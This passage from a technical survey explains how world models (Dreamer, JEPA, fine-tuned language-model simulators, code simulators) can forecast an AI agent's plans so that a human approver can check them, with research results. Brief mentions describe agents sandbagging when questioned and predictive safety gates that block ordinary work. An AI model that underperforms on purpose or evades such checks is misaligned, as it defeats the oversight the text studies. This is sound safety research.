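- representation: max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

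The first two reward the model for giving high probability to what happened. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds its contents fixed during an update. The dynamics loss therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, and the representation loss moves the encoder towards the predictor. Both losses have no effect when the divergence is below 1. Without that limit, the encoder could make its states easy to predict by leaving out information.

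To forecast a plan's outcome, the model encodes the current image and uses no further images. For each action in the plan, it updates the memory, draws the next latent state from the dynamics predictor, and predicts the reward and the chance that the episode ends. Because each draw is random, repeated rollouts can have different outcomes, and the approver can count how many end badly.

It's harder to find out why a forecast ends badly. The approver can look at the decoded images, but the latent numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Tamassia and colleagues partly address this by adding a layer that predicts named properties, such as the robot's coordinates, and calculating the reward only from those. If the model gives a 0.9 chance that the robot is in the goal's column and a 0.8 chance that it is in the goal's row, and treats the two as independent, the chance that it has reached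 the goal is 0.72. They designed the layer so that a user could give the robot a new goal without retraining the model, but an approver could also use it to estimate the probability that the robot enters a forbidden area.

The names are reliable only if the training data include the true values of the properties. If the reward is the only training signal, the network can learn any labelling that predicts the reward in the training task, so a property called "row" might have little to do with rows.

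### Predicting without drawing the picture

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, leaves out the reconstruction loss. In its simplest form, with actions, it consists of

zₜ = E(xₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ), loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(Ē(xₜ₊₁))‖²,

where E is an encoder, P is a predictor and Ē is a second encoder that supplies the target. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one that Ē computes from the next image. Ē is usually a frozen copy of E or a slowly changing average of its past versions. If training could freely adjust both encoders, they could assign the same numbers to every image and reach a loss of zero without learning anything.

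A latent model can be quicker to run because it never has to reproduce details like wallpaper or shadows. *LaLa-World* (2026) trains a model of this general kind, which takes its actions as sentences, and compares it with a model that generates images. Both used the same vision encoder, instructions and training data. Both predicted plausible future states, but the latent model needed less planning time. Plausibility is a weak standard for an approver, though, because a picture of the plate safely on the table looks plausible even if the robot would have dropped it.

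A JEPA's forecast is a list of numbers, and planners typically measure its distance from the latent state of a goal image. Turning the forecast into a picture requires training a separate decoder. The simple form above also gives a single prediction with no probabilities. If a plate falls in half of the recorded cases and stays in the gripper in the other half, the squared loss is lowest when the prediction lies halfway between the two outcomes, which may not correspond to anything that can happen. An approver who needs to know the probability that a plate will break would need a version that also takes a random input, or a model like Dreamer. GURU, the engineering platform described earlier, uses a JEPA but relies on validated software for the final result.

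### Writing out the next state

Many agents call tools and receive only text, which a language model can predict. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that the same objective works on records of interaction. Training on the agent's actions produces a model of the agent, while training on the responses to those actions produces a model of the environment, which learns to assign high probability to each token of the actual response.

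Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this in five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, SciWorld of school science experiments and TextWorld of text adventures. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop and buys a product, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of a large collection of online tools. The researchers recorded runs by an agent based on GPT-4o, including its failures, with 40,000 runs in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing samples. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's response to each action, given the history, and whether the task had succeeded.

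The table shows the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real response. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model working from a prompt, to the much smaller Qwen model after fine-tuning.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
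| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Fine-tuning clearly matters more than size here, although newer models might do better with prompting alone. Exact matching is also a harsh test where the same state can be described in several ways, as in TextWorld. On the other hand, Li and colleagues helped the two highest-scoring models, those for ALFWorld and SciWorld, by giving them a full description of the starting state. That description can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of closed drawers. An approver's model would seldom have such a full description of a live system.

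To test whole plans, the researchers had seven agents carry out tasks inside the fine-tuned model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. These are the average success rates with the Qwen model, in per cent:

| Environment | Agent acts in real environment | Agent acts inside the model | Same actions replayed for real | Replayed ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
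| SciWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

Press reports gave figures of over 90% for structured environments and about 70% for web shopping. These match the last column, which compares plans made in the model with the agent's usual performance. The share of plans that worked was much lower in most cases, and in WebShop about four in five plans failed.

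An approver cares more about whether success in the model predicts success in reality, and some large errors are hard to see in the averages. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo completed 50.0% of tasks in the model but only 36.6% when its actions were replayed in reality, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 45.6% to 57.9%. These two errors nearly cancel out in the average. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time in the model but only 69.4% of the time in reality, so someone who relied on that forecast to approve its plans would have been wrong about three times in ten.

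Much of the trouble in WebShop came from the search results, because the model had to invent a list of products. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An approver could likewise let the agent run harmless lookups for real and use the model only to forecast the actions that change something.

Another experiment used the model much as an approver would. Before an agent paid for its basket, the model predicted whether the purchase would succeed, and the agent paid only if the model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing more checks didn't always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate reached only 25.6%.

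### Writing the simulator as a program

A language model that predicts each of the environment's responses separately can make a new mistake every time. If it instead writes the environment's rules as a program, any mistakes are in the code, where people can look for them. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this approach using OpenWorld, a framework from Schwoebel's company, Quome. The paper is mainly about using such programs to generate training examples for language models, but it also compares the programs with other prediction methods.

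A user describes the state as a record of named variables, lists the possible actions and writes the rules in plain language. The user also declares invariants, which are conditions that should always hold, such as "no count is negative". A language model then writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The framework accepts the function if it has the right form and keeps the invariants true on a set of test cases. A second language model can also compare the function with the rules.

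"Verified" therefore means less here than it did for Dafny, because the tests cover only selected cases and a program can satisfy every invariant while following the wrong rules. When a weak 3-billion-parameter model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, although none handled every case correctly.

One of the test environments is a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. At certain steps, the team gains one bug for every four units of debt, rounded down. Schwoebel and colleagues ran programs for this and two other environments through 24 sequences of 20 actions, and the programs were exactly right in all 24. The same 7-billion-parameter language model, predicting one step at a time from the same rules, didn't get an entire sequence right in any of the 24. A program ran about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took three seconds per step. When the numbers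 in the states were ten times larger than usual, the program was still always right, but a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions was always wrong.

The comparison favors the programs somewhat. The language model had no fine-tuning of the kind Li and colleagues used, the neural network was simple, and the main tests did not include a trained Dreamer. The programs also started with the written rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues supplied only recorded transitions, without the rules, the resulting program was right on 43% of test cases. That was still better than the neural network's score of zero on unusually large numbers, but it isn't accurate enough for approving plans.

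Larger language models did no better, because the recordings seldom showed what happens when debt is high. Choosing informative actions helped more. A procedure that did this took 11.2 transitions on average to find the right rule set among 108 candidates. Random actions took 14.7 and never identified the right set in two of the five cases. An approver's logs probably have the same gap as the recordings, since a well-run company avoids the conditions that would show how its systems fail. Filling that gap would require a test environment where failures are harmless.

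The programs also became less accurate as the number of interacting rules grew. They were right on all the test cases with four rules, 53% with eight, and 15% with sixteen. These figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model writing a single function, so a stronger model or a set of smaller functions might do better. Schwoebel and colleagues also restrict their claims to environments that people can describe in named variables and rules, and they leave images to learned models.

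Within that limit, a program gives an approver a lot to inspect. An engineer can read it, correct a line and run it again. A program for the server example might set capacity to 100 times the number of servers in service and report an overload when demand exceeds that capacity. The program would still need a separate source for the distribution of demand. In one experiment, programs for a queue reproduced an arrival probability of 0.3 to within 1.2 percentage points, but the rules they started from already included that figure.

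### A program that runs but describes something else

Written rules leave room for interpretation, and most situations don't have any. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on turning descriptions of situations into formal games. Each game lists the players, the states, what each player can do and observe, and the probability of each result. The paper checked separately whether each game ran, whether its structure matched a reference, and whether it contained the important elements of the description.

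For the structural check, they used nine small games for which they had written references. Each language model attempted each game three times, for 135 attempts. Of these, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The comparison covered the first three transitions and ignored differences in names and order. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined the share of the reference that the generated model reproduced with the share of the generated model that the reference supported. The average score was 0.366.

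Claude Opus 5 had the lowest average, 0.171, although all 27 of the models it produced ran. It tended to add things. One game had two bid levels and instructions not to invent others, but Claude Opus 5 used four and produced 101 states, so a planner could recommend a bid that doesn't exist. In more open-ended situations, the other four language models tended to leave things out.

Some of these differences may be harmless. Two people could reasonably divide the same situation into different states, and the score penalizes that. Djaffal and colleagues also didn't measure whether the differences led to worse plans. But all 135 games passed an automatic checklist of required elements, so an approver would have learned almost nothing from it. Naming a country in a scenario also changed the structure of the generated models but barely changed the checklist scores.

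How a model handles chance is especially important for forecasting. In the open-ended situations, 10 of 11 valid models from Claude Opus 5 included random outcomes, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An approver who used a model without random outcomes would see only one predicted outcome for each plan, with no sign that others were possible.

Running the program on past transitions would catch some errors, but it isn't enough by itself. Schwoebel and colleagues tested a simple method that looks up the most similar recorded transition. It reproduced all eight test sequences perfectly but was right on only 30% of cases chosen to cover every rule. The approver also needs test cases for rare conditions, written by someone who knows what should happen.

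### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

All these models take work to build, but the agent that wrote the plan may already contain a good one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, and that someone can recover the model by observing the agent's choices.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it sees the whole state. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach state A, then take action b", or a choice between several sequences. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is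 the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The recovery procedure infers probabilities from how the agent pursues either-or goals, so the agent never has to state one. Suppose we want to know the timeout rate of the command that returns a server to service. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: begin with action A and then get at most k timeouts in 100 uses of the command, or begin with action B and then get more than k. If the true rate is 10%, a competent agent will choose B when k is 5, because more than five timeouts are likely, and A when k is 15. We vary k to find where the choice changes, which should be near 10.

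The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.045 for a true probability of 0.1. But for a true probability of 0.001, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this definition and still contain very little information about rare events. This gap is serious for an approver because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the customer database may be the main reason to hesitate.

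A second theorem shows that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the first theorem's assumption.

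Real systems break other assumptions. A database deleted without a backup can't be recovered, demand changes over time, and the monitor may not show that a disk is failing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose at random. The theorem is still about the information contained in the agent's choices, and it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent that performed below its ability when questioned would also yield a wrong model.

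### Whose model to use

Using the agent's own model to make the forecast takes little effort, and the agent may have more experience of the tools than anyone else. But the model may be hard to examine. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) notes that in current agents the model's parts are usually spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controlling code.

A more basic problem is that the agent has probably already used its model to choose the plan. Suppose it considers ten plans, each with an 80% chance of success, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It proposes the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 88% on average. Rechecking that plan with the same model would give 88% again. A second model with unrelated errors would give about 80% on average, the true figure.

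The agent's experience may also be too narrow. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan et al., 2026) distinguishes a model of how the environment responds to any sequence of actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. The second model can be much simpler. In one example, the agent can either hold the environment's hidden state or reset it at random. Predicting the effect of every possible sequence of actions requires a model with infinitely many states, but a finite number is enough for an agent that never holds more than twice in a row.

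A compact model fitted to that agent's records could predict its usual runs perfectly and still be useless for forecasting a third hold. As with ProbGuard's chains, the records lack data on any action the approver wants to consider that the agent doesn't usually take.

A separate model built from the same records would have the same gap. Li and colleagues found that a SciWorld model trained only on GPT-4o's runs transferred poorly to the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed plans succeeded at 0.49 times its normal rate. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised this to 0.81. A simulator written by a second language model may not make independent errors either, because both language models could misread the same ambiguous rule. Schwoebel and colleagues caught every error in one set of programs by comparing each program with the majority, but they warn that this fails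 when the programs share a mistake.

None of these studies directly compares an agent's own forecasts with independent ones, but the reasons for independence are strong enough that an approver should normally use a separate model for any plan that could do serious damage. Preferably, that model should be built from different data or from rules that people have checked. The agent's own forecast is still worth recording. If the independent model predicts an outage and the agent doesn't, someone should find out why before the plan runs.

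Which separate model to build depends mainly on what the agent observes and whether anyone can write down the rules.

| Setting | Suitable model | What it needs | What the approver can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot with cameras, where the approver needs probabilities | Latent-state model with prediction heads, such as Dreamer | Recorded images, actions and rewards | Decoded images, and named properties if the training data include their true values |
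| A robot with cameras, where speed matters most | JEPA | Video with recorded actions | Distance from a goal, and images if someone trains a decoder |
| Text tools with regular behaviour | Fine-tuned language model | Tens of thousands of runs, preferably by several agents | Predicted responses |
| Text tools with unpredictable results, such as search | Fine-tuned language model combined with real lookups | Recorded runs and safe access to the lookups | Real results and predicted responses |
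| A procedure with a few clear rules | Program | Written rules, known probabilities and test cases for rare conditions | Every line of the code |

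## Running the plan forward and comparing alternatives

To judge a plan with a world model, the approver has to run the model many times on the plan and its alternatives, give each outcome a numerical score and compare the scores. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes the purpose as trying out options with little effort before making a high-stakes or irreversible move. An agent can use the same procedure to choose its own next action, and most experiments have tested it this way.

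### One round of the procedure

1. Fix the starting state. Take what the monitors show now. If something important is hidden, such as a failing disk, draw it at random for each rollout from the possibilities that fit the readings.
2. List the candidate plans, including doing nothing.
3. Run each candidate through the model many times, up to a fixed number of steps called the horizon.
4. Give each rollout a loss, and combine the losses into one score per candidate.
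5. If the best candidate beats doing nothing, carry out its first step only.
6. Observe the real state and start again.

The list includes doing nothing because that can also end badly. If the company in the server example waits until night to install its patch, it avoids the daytime overload but leaves the security flaw open for several more hours. The approver will find it hard to judge a 2% chance of an outage without knowing whether the chance from waiting is 1% or 10%. Running every candidate against the same random draws of demand also helps, so that one plan doesn't look better just because its rollouts had quiet days.

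Carrying out one step at a time limits the damage from a bad forecast. If the agent takes server 1 out of service and finds that demand is 320 requests a second instead of the predicted 290, it can put the server back before patching anything. This works only for steps the agent can reverse, so the approver has to judge the consequences of a payment or a deletion in advance. The agent may also change its plan after each observation, but the new plan must pass the exact check too.

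### Choosing which plans to run

Ten possible actions over five steps give 100,000 sequences, too many to simulate a thousand times each. Model predictive control, a method from engineering, reduces the work by looking only a few steps ahead. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as simulating each candidate action over a short horizon, scoring the results, executing the best action and repeating the process from the new observation. The candidates can come from a language model or from random sampling. However, harm beyond the horizon doesn't affect the score. A one-step forecast of taking a server out of service for a patch at 7 a.m. may look fine even if the patch won't finish before the morning rush.

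Tree search builds plans one action at a time and spends more of its effort on those that look promising. The tree starts at the current state, and each branch is an action. In Monte Carlo tree search, a common version picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score of the rollouts that began with that action, n is the number of those rollouts, N is the total for all actions and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.5, one action has averaged 0.6 over ten rollouts, and another has averaged 0.5 over two. The formula gives about 0.85 for the first action and 1.06 for the second, so the search tries the second again. Its average is lower, but two rollouts are too few to dismiss it.

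A web agent can also search a tree without a world model, by clicking through pages and going back when a path looks poor. Gu and colleagues compare their method with an agent that does this on copies of websites, where it goes back by resetting the copy and repeating its earlier clicks. A live shop can't be reset after the agent has placed an order, so on real sites the agent has to search inside a model.

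### Turning outcomes into a score

The simplest score is the expected loss, the average loss over all rollouts. Another is the probability of a specific bad event, such as an outage. A third is the average loss in the worst few per cent of rollouts, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk.

These scores can rank the same plans differently. Suppose a company wants to move its customer database off an old machine. It can move everything in one night, which costs nothing extra but occasionally fails halfway and takes a day to repair. Or it can run the old and new machines side by side for a week, which costs $400 and causes more outages, but only short ones. The approver simulates each of these options 1,000 times, along with a third option of waiting another week.

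| Option | Rollouts with an outage | Loss with an outage | Loss otherwise | Expected loss | Chance of an outage | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in one night | 10 | $50,000 | $0 | $500 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Run side by side | 40 | $5,000 | $400 | $584 | 4% | $4,080 |
| Wait a week | 20 | $60,000 | $0 | $1,200 | 2% | $24,000 |

Moving in one night has the lowest expected loss and the lowest chance of an outage, but running side by side is much better in the worst 5% of cases. A large company that moves databases every month might reasonably choose the one-night move, while a small one that couldn't survive a $50,000 loss should choose to run side by side.

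The ranking also depends on how the approver defines the bad event. If it is "a loss above $20,000" instead of "an outage", the chance is 1% for the one-night move and zero for running side by side, which reverses their order. Waiting has a lower chance of an outage than running side by side, but it is the worst option on both other scores.

A loss can include the resources a plan uses as well as the damage it does. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes that world models should also predict the resources each action will use, such as running time or computing. An agent could then try quick actions that need little computing before committing to one that takes hours. The approver would still have to decide how many hours of computing to use to reduce risk by one percentage point.

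### What a thousand clean rollouts can show

A score from rollouts is an estimate. With ten outages in 1,000 rollouts, the true outage rate in the model could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, at 95% confidence. That puts the expected loss of the one-night move between about $240 and $920, so the $84 difference between the two plans may be due to chance. If the true difference is $84, the approver would need about 28,000 independent rollouts of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the same confidence level.

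It's tempting to treat a plan with no failures as safe. If a plan fails in the model with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% whenever

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean rollouts, the approver can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure probability is below about 0.3%. That may be far too high for an action that thousands of customers will trigger.

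Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts, or 1.5 million predictions for a five-step plan. At the speeds Schwoebel and colleagues measured, a simulator written as a program would need less than two minutes, while their language model would need 52 days.

The bound also assumes that the approver chose the plan before seeing the rollouts. Suppose an agent tests 50 plans with 1,000 rollouts each, and each plan has a 0.3% chance of failure. Two or three will probably show no failures by luck. Running the chosen plan again with fresh random draws corrects for this.

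Running more rollouts does not correct an error in the model. If a robot model has learned only from runs in which the plate arrived safely, it may never predict a dropped plate. In the server example, the model underestimated the spread of nighttime demand, and more rollouts would only reproduce that low estimate more precisely. Testing the model is especially important because a planner can favour a plan precisely because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well.

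### Web agents that predict the next page

Research on look-ahead for web agents began to grow quickly in late 2024 with two papers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, were partly motivated by agents that repeatedly bought the same non-refundable plane ticket. They first tested whether language models could predict the result of a click. Given a page, an action and two possible next pages, four leading models picked the right one 54.75% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

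In a second test, the models had to pick the right action from ten candidates, and they did much better when they also saw what each action would lead to. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% with only the current page to 73% with the outcomes as well. These outcomes were real, so the improvement shows how much good forecasts could help but doesn't measure the quality of the models' own forecasts.

Chae and colleagues trained a language model on recorded clicks to forecast what a click will do. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so the model learned to predict a short description of the changes. A program listed what was added, deleted or updated, and a language model turned each list into a description for training. Their agent samples several actions, predicts the result of each, has another language model score the predictions and takes the action with the best score. They report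 that this cost 6.8 times less and ran 5.3 times faster than tree search on the actual pages.

Gu and colleagues built a similar system called WebDreamer. A language model suggests actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a world model describes how the page would change, and GPT-4o rates the simulated result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the ratings from several simulations, takes the highest-rated action, and repeats the process on the new page. They also trained a world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million automatically collected interactions with websites. The table shows success rates in per cent.

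| Benchmark | Tasks | No look-ahead | WebDreamer with GPT-4o | WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of sites) | 233 | 17.6 | 23.6 | 21.9 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 | not feasible |

The average VisualWebArena task took 68 to 88 seconds without look-ahead, depending on the site. WebDreamer took 179 to 234 seconds, and tree search took 749 to 972. WebDreamer's extra time, about two minutes, matters little if the agent is shopping while its user does something else.

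The gains are less certain than they look in the table. On Mind2Web-Live, the improvement with GPT-4o is five more completed tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gain is about −2 to 24. But there was a gain on all three benchmarks, and most of the improvement disappeared when Gu and colleagues had the scorer rank the actions without simulating them.

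The quality of the predictions also mattered. WebDreamer did slightly worse than the agent without look-ahead on two of the three benchmarks when an untrained 7-billion-parameter model made the predictions.

These papers measured task success. WebDreamer's score has no separate deduction for side effects, such as signing the user up for a newsletter. An approver could use the same simulations but would need to score them for damage as well as progress.

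### Looking several steps ahead

WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps, it began to simulate clicks on elements that weren't on its own predicted page. All the simulated paths then looked plausible, which made them harder to tell apart.

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps ahead to imagine, from zero to five on the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld. The agent writes each action and the world model writes its result. The agent then reviews the imagined run for problems before it acts. It imagines one future at each decision instead of comparing several, so the method doesn't give a probability of failure.

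This table shows success rates on ALFWorld's 140 test tasks, using the Qwen3-8B language model without further training of the agent.

| Method | World model? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting | No | 19.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts, a form of tree search | Yes | 16.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | 25.0 |
| Choosing among several suggested actions | No | 36.4 |
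| Imagine-then-Plan | Yes | 41.4 |

The fourth row is the most informative because that method used about as much computing as Imagine-then-Plan but made no predictions. It achieved about three quarters of Imagine-then-Plan's improvement over ReAct. The world model apparently added the remaining five percentage points, or seven tasks. Tree search did poorly here despite having a world model, so a more elaborate search doesn't necessarily produce better plans.

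On other benchmarks, Imagine-then-Plan had a success rate of 25.3% in WebShop, compared with 18.6% for ReAct, and 35% in StableToolBench, where agents call online tools, compared with 26% for ReAct. On unfamiliar science experiments, it reached 19.9% and ReAct reached 8.6%, but an older planner called RAP reached 27.1%.

A version with look-ahead and a trained agent reached 88.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 70.7% for an agent trained only to imitate expert runs. Much of that gain may come from the extra training, because the look-ahead version scored 71.4% without its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and receives rewards.

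Look-ahead also slowed the agent down. The trained version's median decision took 14.2 seconds, including 7.8 seconds spent imagining future steps, and one decision in twenty took more than half a minute. Success peaked at three imagined steps, because predictions became less accurate further ahead. These results give an approver little reason to trust a forecast of a twenty-step plan, although a model too inaccurate to choose the next click might still detect a large risk later on. Liu and colleagues, too, counted only completed tasks.

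Yang argues that the case for world models is strongest where real attempts are expensive or dangerous, such as training an agent on someone's live financial account. She proposes that agents practise mostly in the model and use the real world to collect data and check results. Her position paper reports no success rates of its own. The published tests of look-ahead mostly use benchmarks in which mistakes do little harm, so they provide little evidence about the situations she describes.

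### Giving the agent a simulator

A better world model doesn't help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction errors by giving agents an exact copy of the environment. Before acting, an agent could try actions of its choice in the copy, including repeats, within a limit on total steps. Nine models that process both images and text attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

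Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models, left one unchanged, and raised the two GPT-5 models' rates by one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick's rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%, even though it used the simulator in more than 99% of tasks. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of tasks, but its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before every action, performance dropped further.

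The agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress. They also misread results. Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, though harder tasks could explain both the extra calls and the lower success rate.

In Chae and colleagues' study, GPT-4o chose better web actions when it could see the outcomes of all ten candidates, but in Qian and colleagues' tasks its success fell from 40% to 36% with a perfect simulator. The tasks are very different, so this isn't a direct comparison. A likely reason for the difference is that Chae and colleagues showed the model the alternatives side by side, while Qian and colleagues let the agent decide what to simulate and when to stop. Qian and colleagues note that agents tend to use a simulator to confirm one idea, and they recommend simulating several. An agent given a simulator as an optional tool may not use it,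 or may do worse with it, so an approver should have an ordinary program run the comparison, with a fixed list of candidates and a fixed number of rollouts.

The measure was again task success, so a robot that failed safely and one that broke something on the way would both count as failures.

### Using forecasts to prevent harm

*SafePred* (2026) predicts the risks of an action before an agent carries it out on a computer. When powerful closed models made the predictions, it improved a GPT-4o agent's compliance with safety policies and its task success on the OS-Harm benchmark. Open models without extra training often flagged reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

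In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more agents and found less consistent benefits. Four agent models worked on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions: with no forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a gate that blocked actions with risky forecasts and prompted the agent to revise.

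Optional forecasts had little effect. On the digital tasks, the safety score fell for two models and rose for two, by at most 3.4 points out of 100. Agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. The gate had a larger effect, as shown in the table, which compares it with no forecasts.

| Agent model | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed safely (%) |
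|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate improved the safety score on digital tasks for every model, but the models usually completed less work. On these tasks it used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without forecasts, and on household tasks 3.2 times as many. The household results are mixed, and some of the differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested an optional forecast, yet its safe completion rate was 22.0% with the option and 27.5% without it. Unless offering forecasts changed its behaviour, chance can move these figures by five points or more.

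The digital safety score counts violations of limits on tools, resources and the flow of information. An exact check could enforce many such limits without any forecast. The score therefore doesn't measure how much harm forecasts prevent among plans that break no rule, where forecasts would be most useful. The household measure comes closer to doing so because it checks for unsafe conditions during and after the task, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

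Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1, but the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Studies that claim forecasts make agents safer therefore need to compare their results with those of a gate that uses meaningless forecasts, and to report the amount of work completed alongside the safety score.

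In another test, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the run. Checking each action accurately wasn't enough, because the agent could still make an unsafe choice several steps later. An approver who sees the whole plan can at least run those later steps forward too, though this helps only if the agent follows the plan.

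## Testing how far the forecast can be trusted

Running the later steps of a plan through a world model helps only if the model is still accurate at those steps. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets every step of a 50-step rollout right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To get every step right in 90% of such rollouts, it would need a probability of about 0.998 at each step. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a long forecast will be, and some of a model's faults don't show in any accuracy figure.

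### Errors that build up from step to step

Predictions can also be slightly wrong, and each one is the starting point for the next. Suppose every step adds an error of at most ε, and the system multiplies any error already present by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this limit grows roughly in proportion to L^H when L is above 1. In that case, the system can magnify small differences. When L is below 1, small differences shrink and the limit levels off. With a new error of 1 request a second at each step, the limit after 20 steps is about 57 requests a second if L is 1.1, 20 if L is 1, and 9 if L is 0.9.

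*SmallWorlds* (2025) found a similar contrast among four world models in small test environments. MoSim's error was relatively low over a few steps but then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors changed less as the forecast got longer. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

To check for this problem, an approver can test the model on recorded runs that were not used to train it. The approver gives the model each run's starting state and actions, then measures its error after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. An error that is small at the first step but large at the twentieth suggests the problem is present. How far ahead the approver can trust the model depends on how much error the decision can tolerate. If the limit is 300 requests a second, an error of 30 is harmless when the forecast is 200, but when the forecast is 290 it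 could hide a breach.

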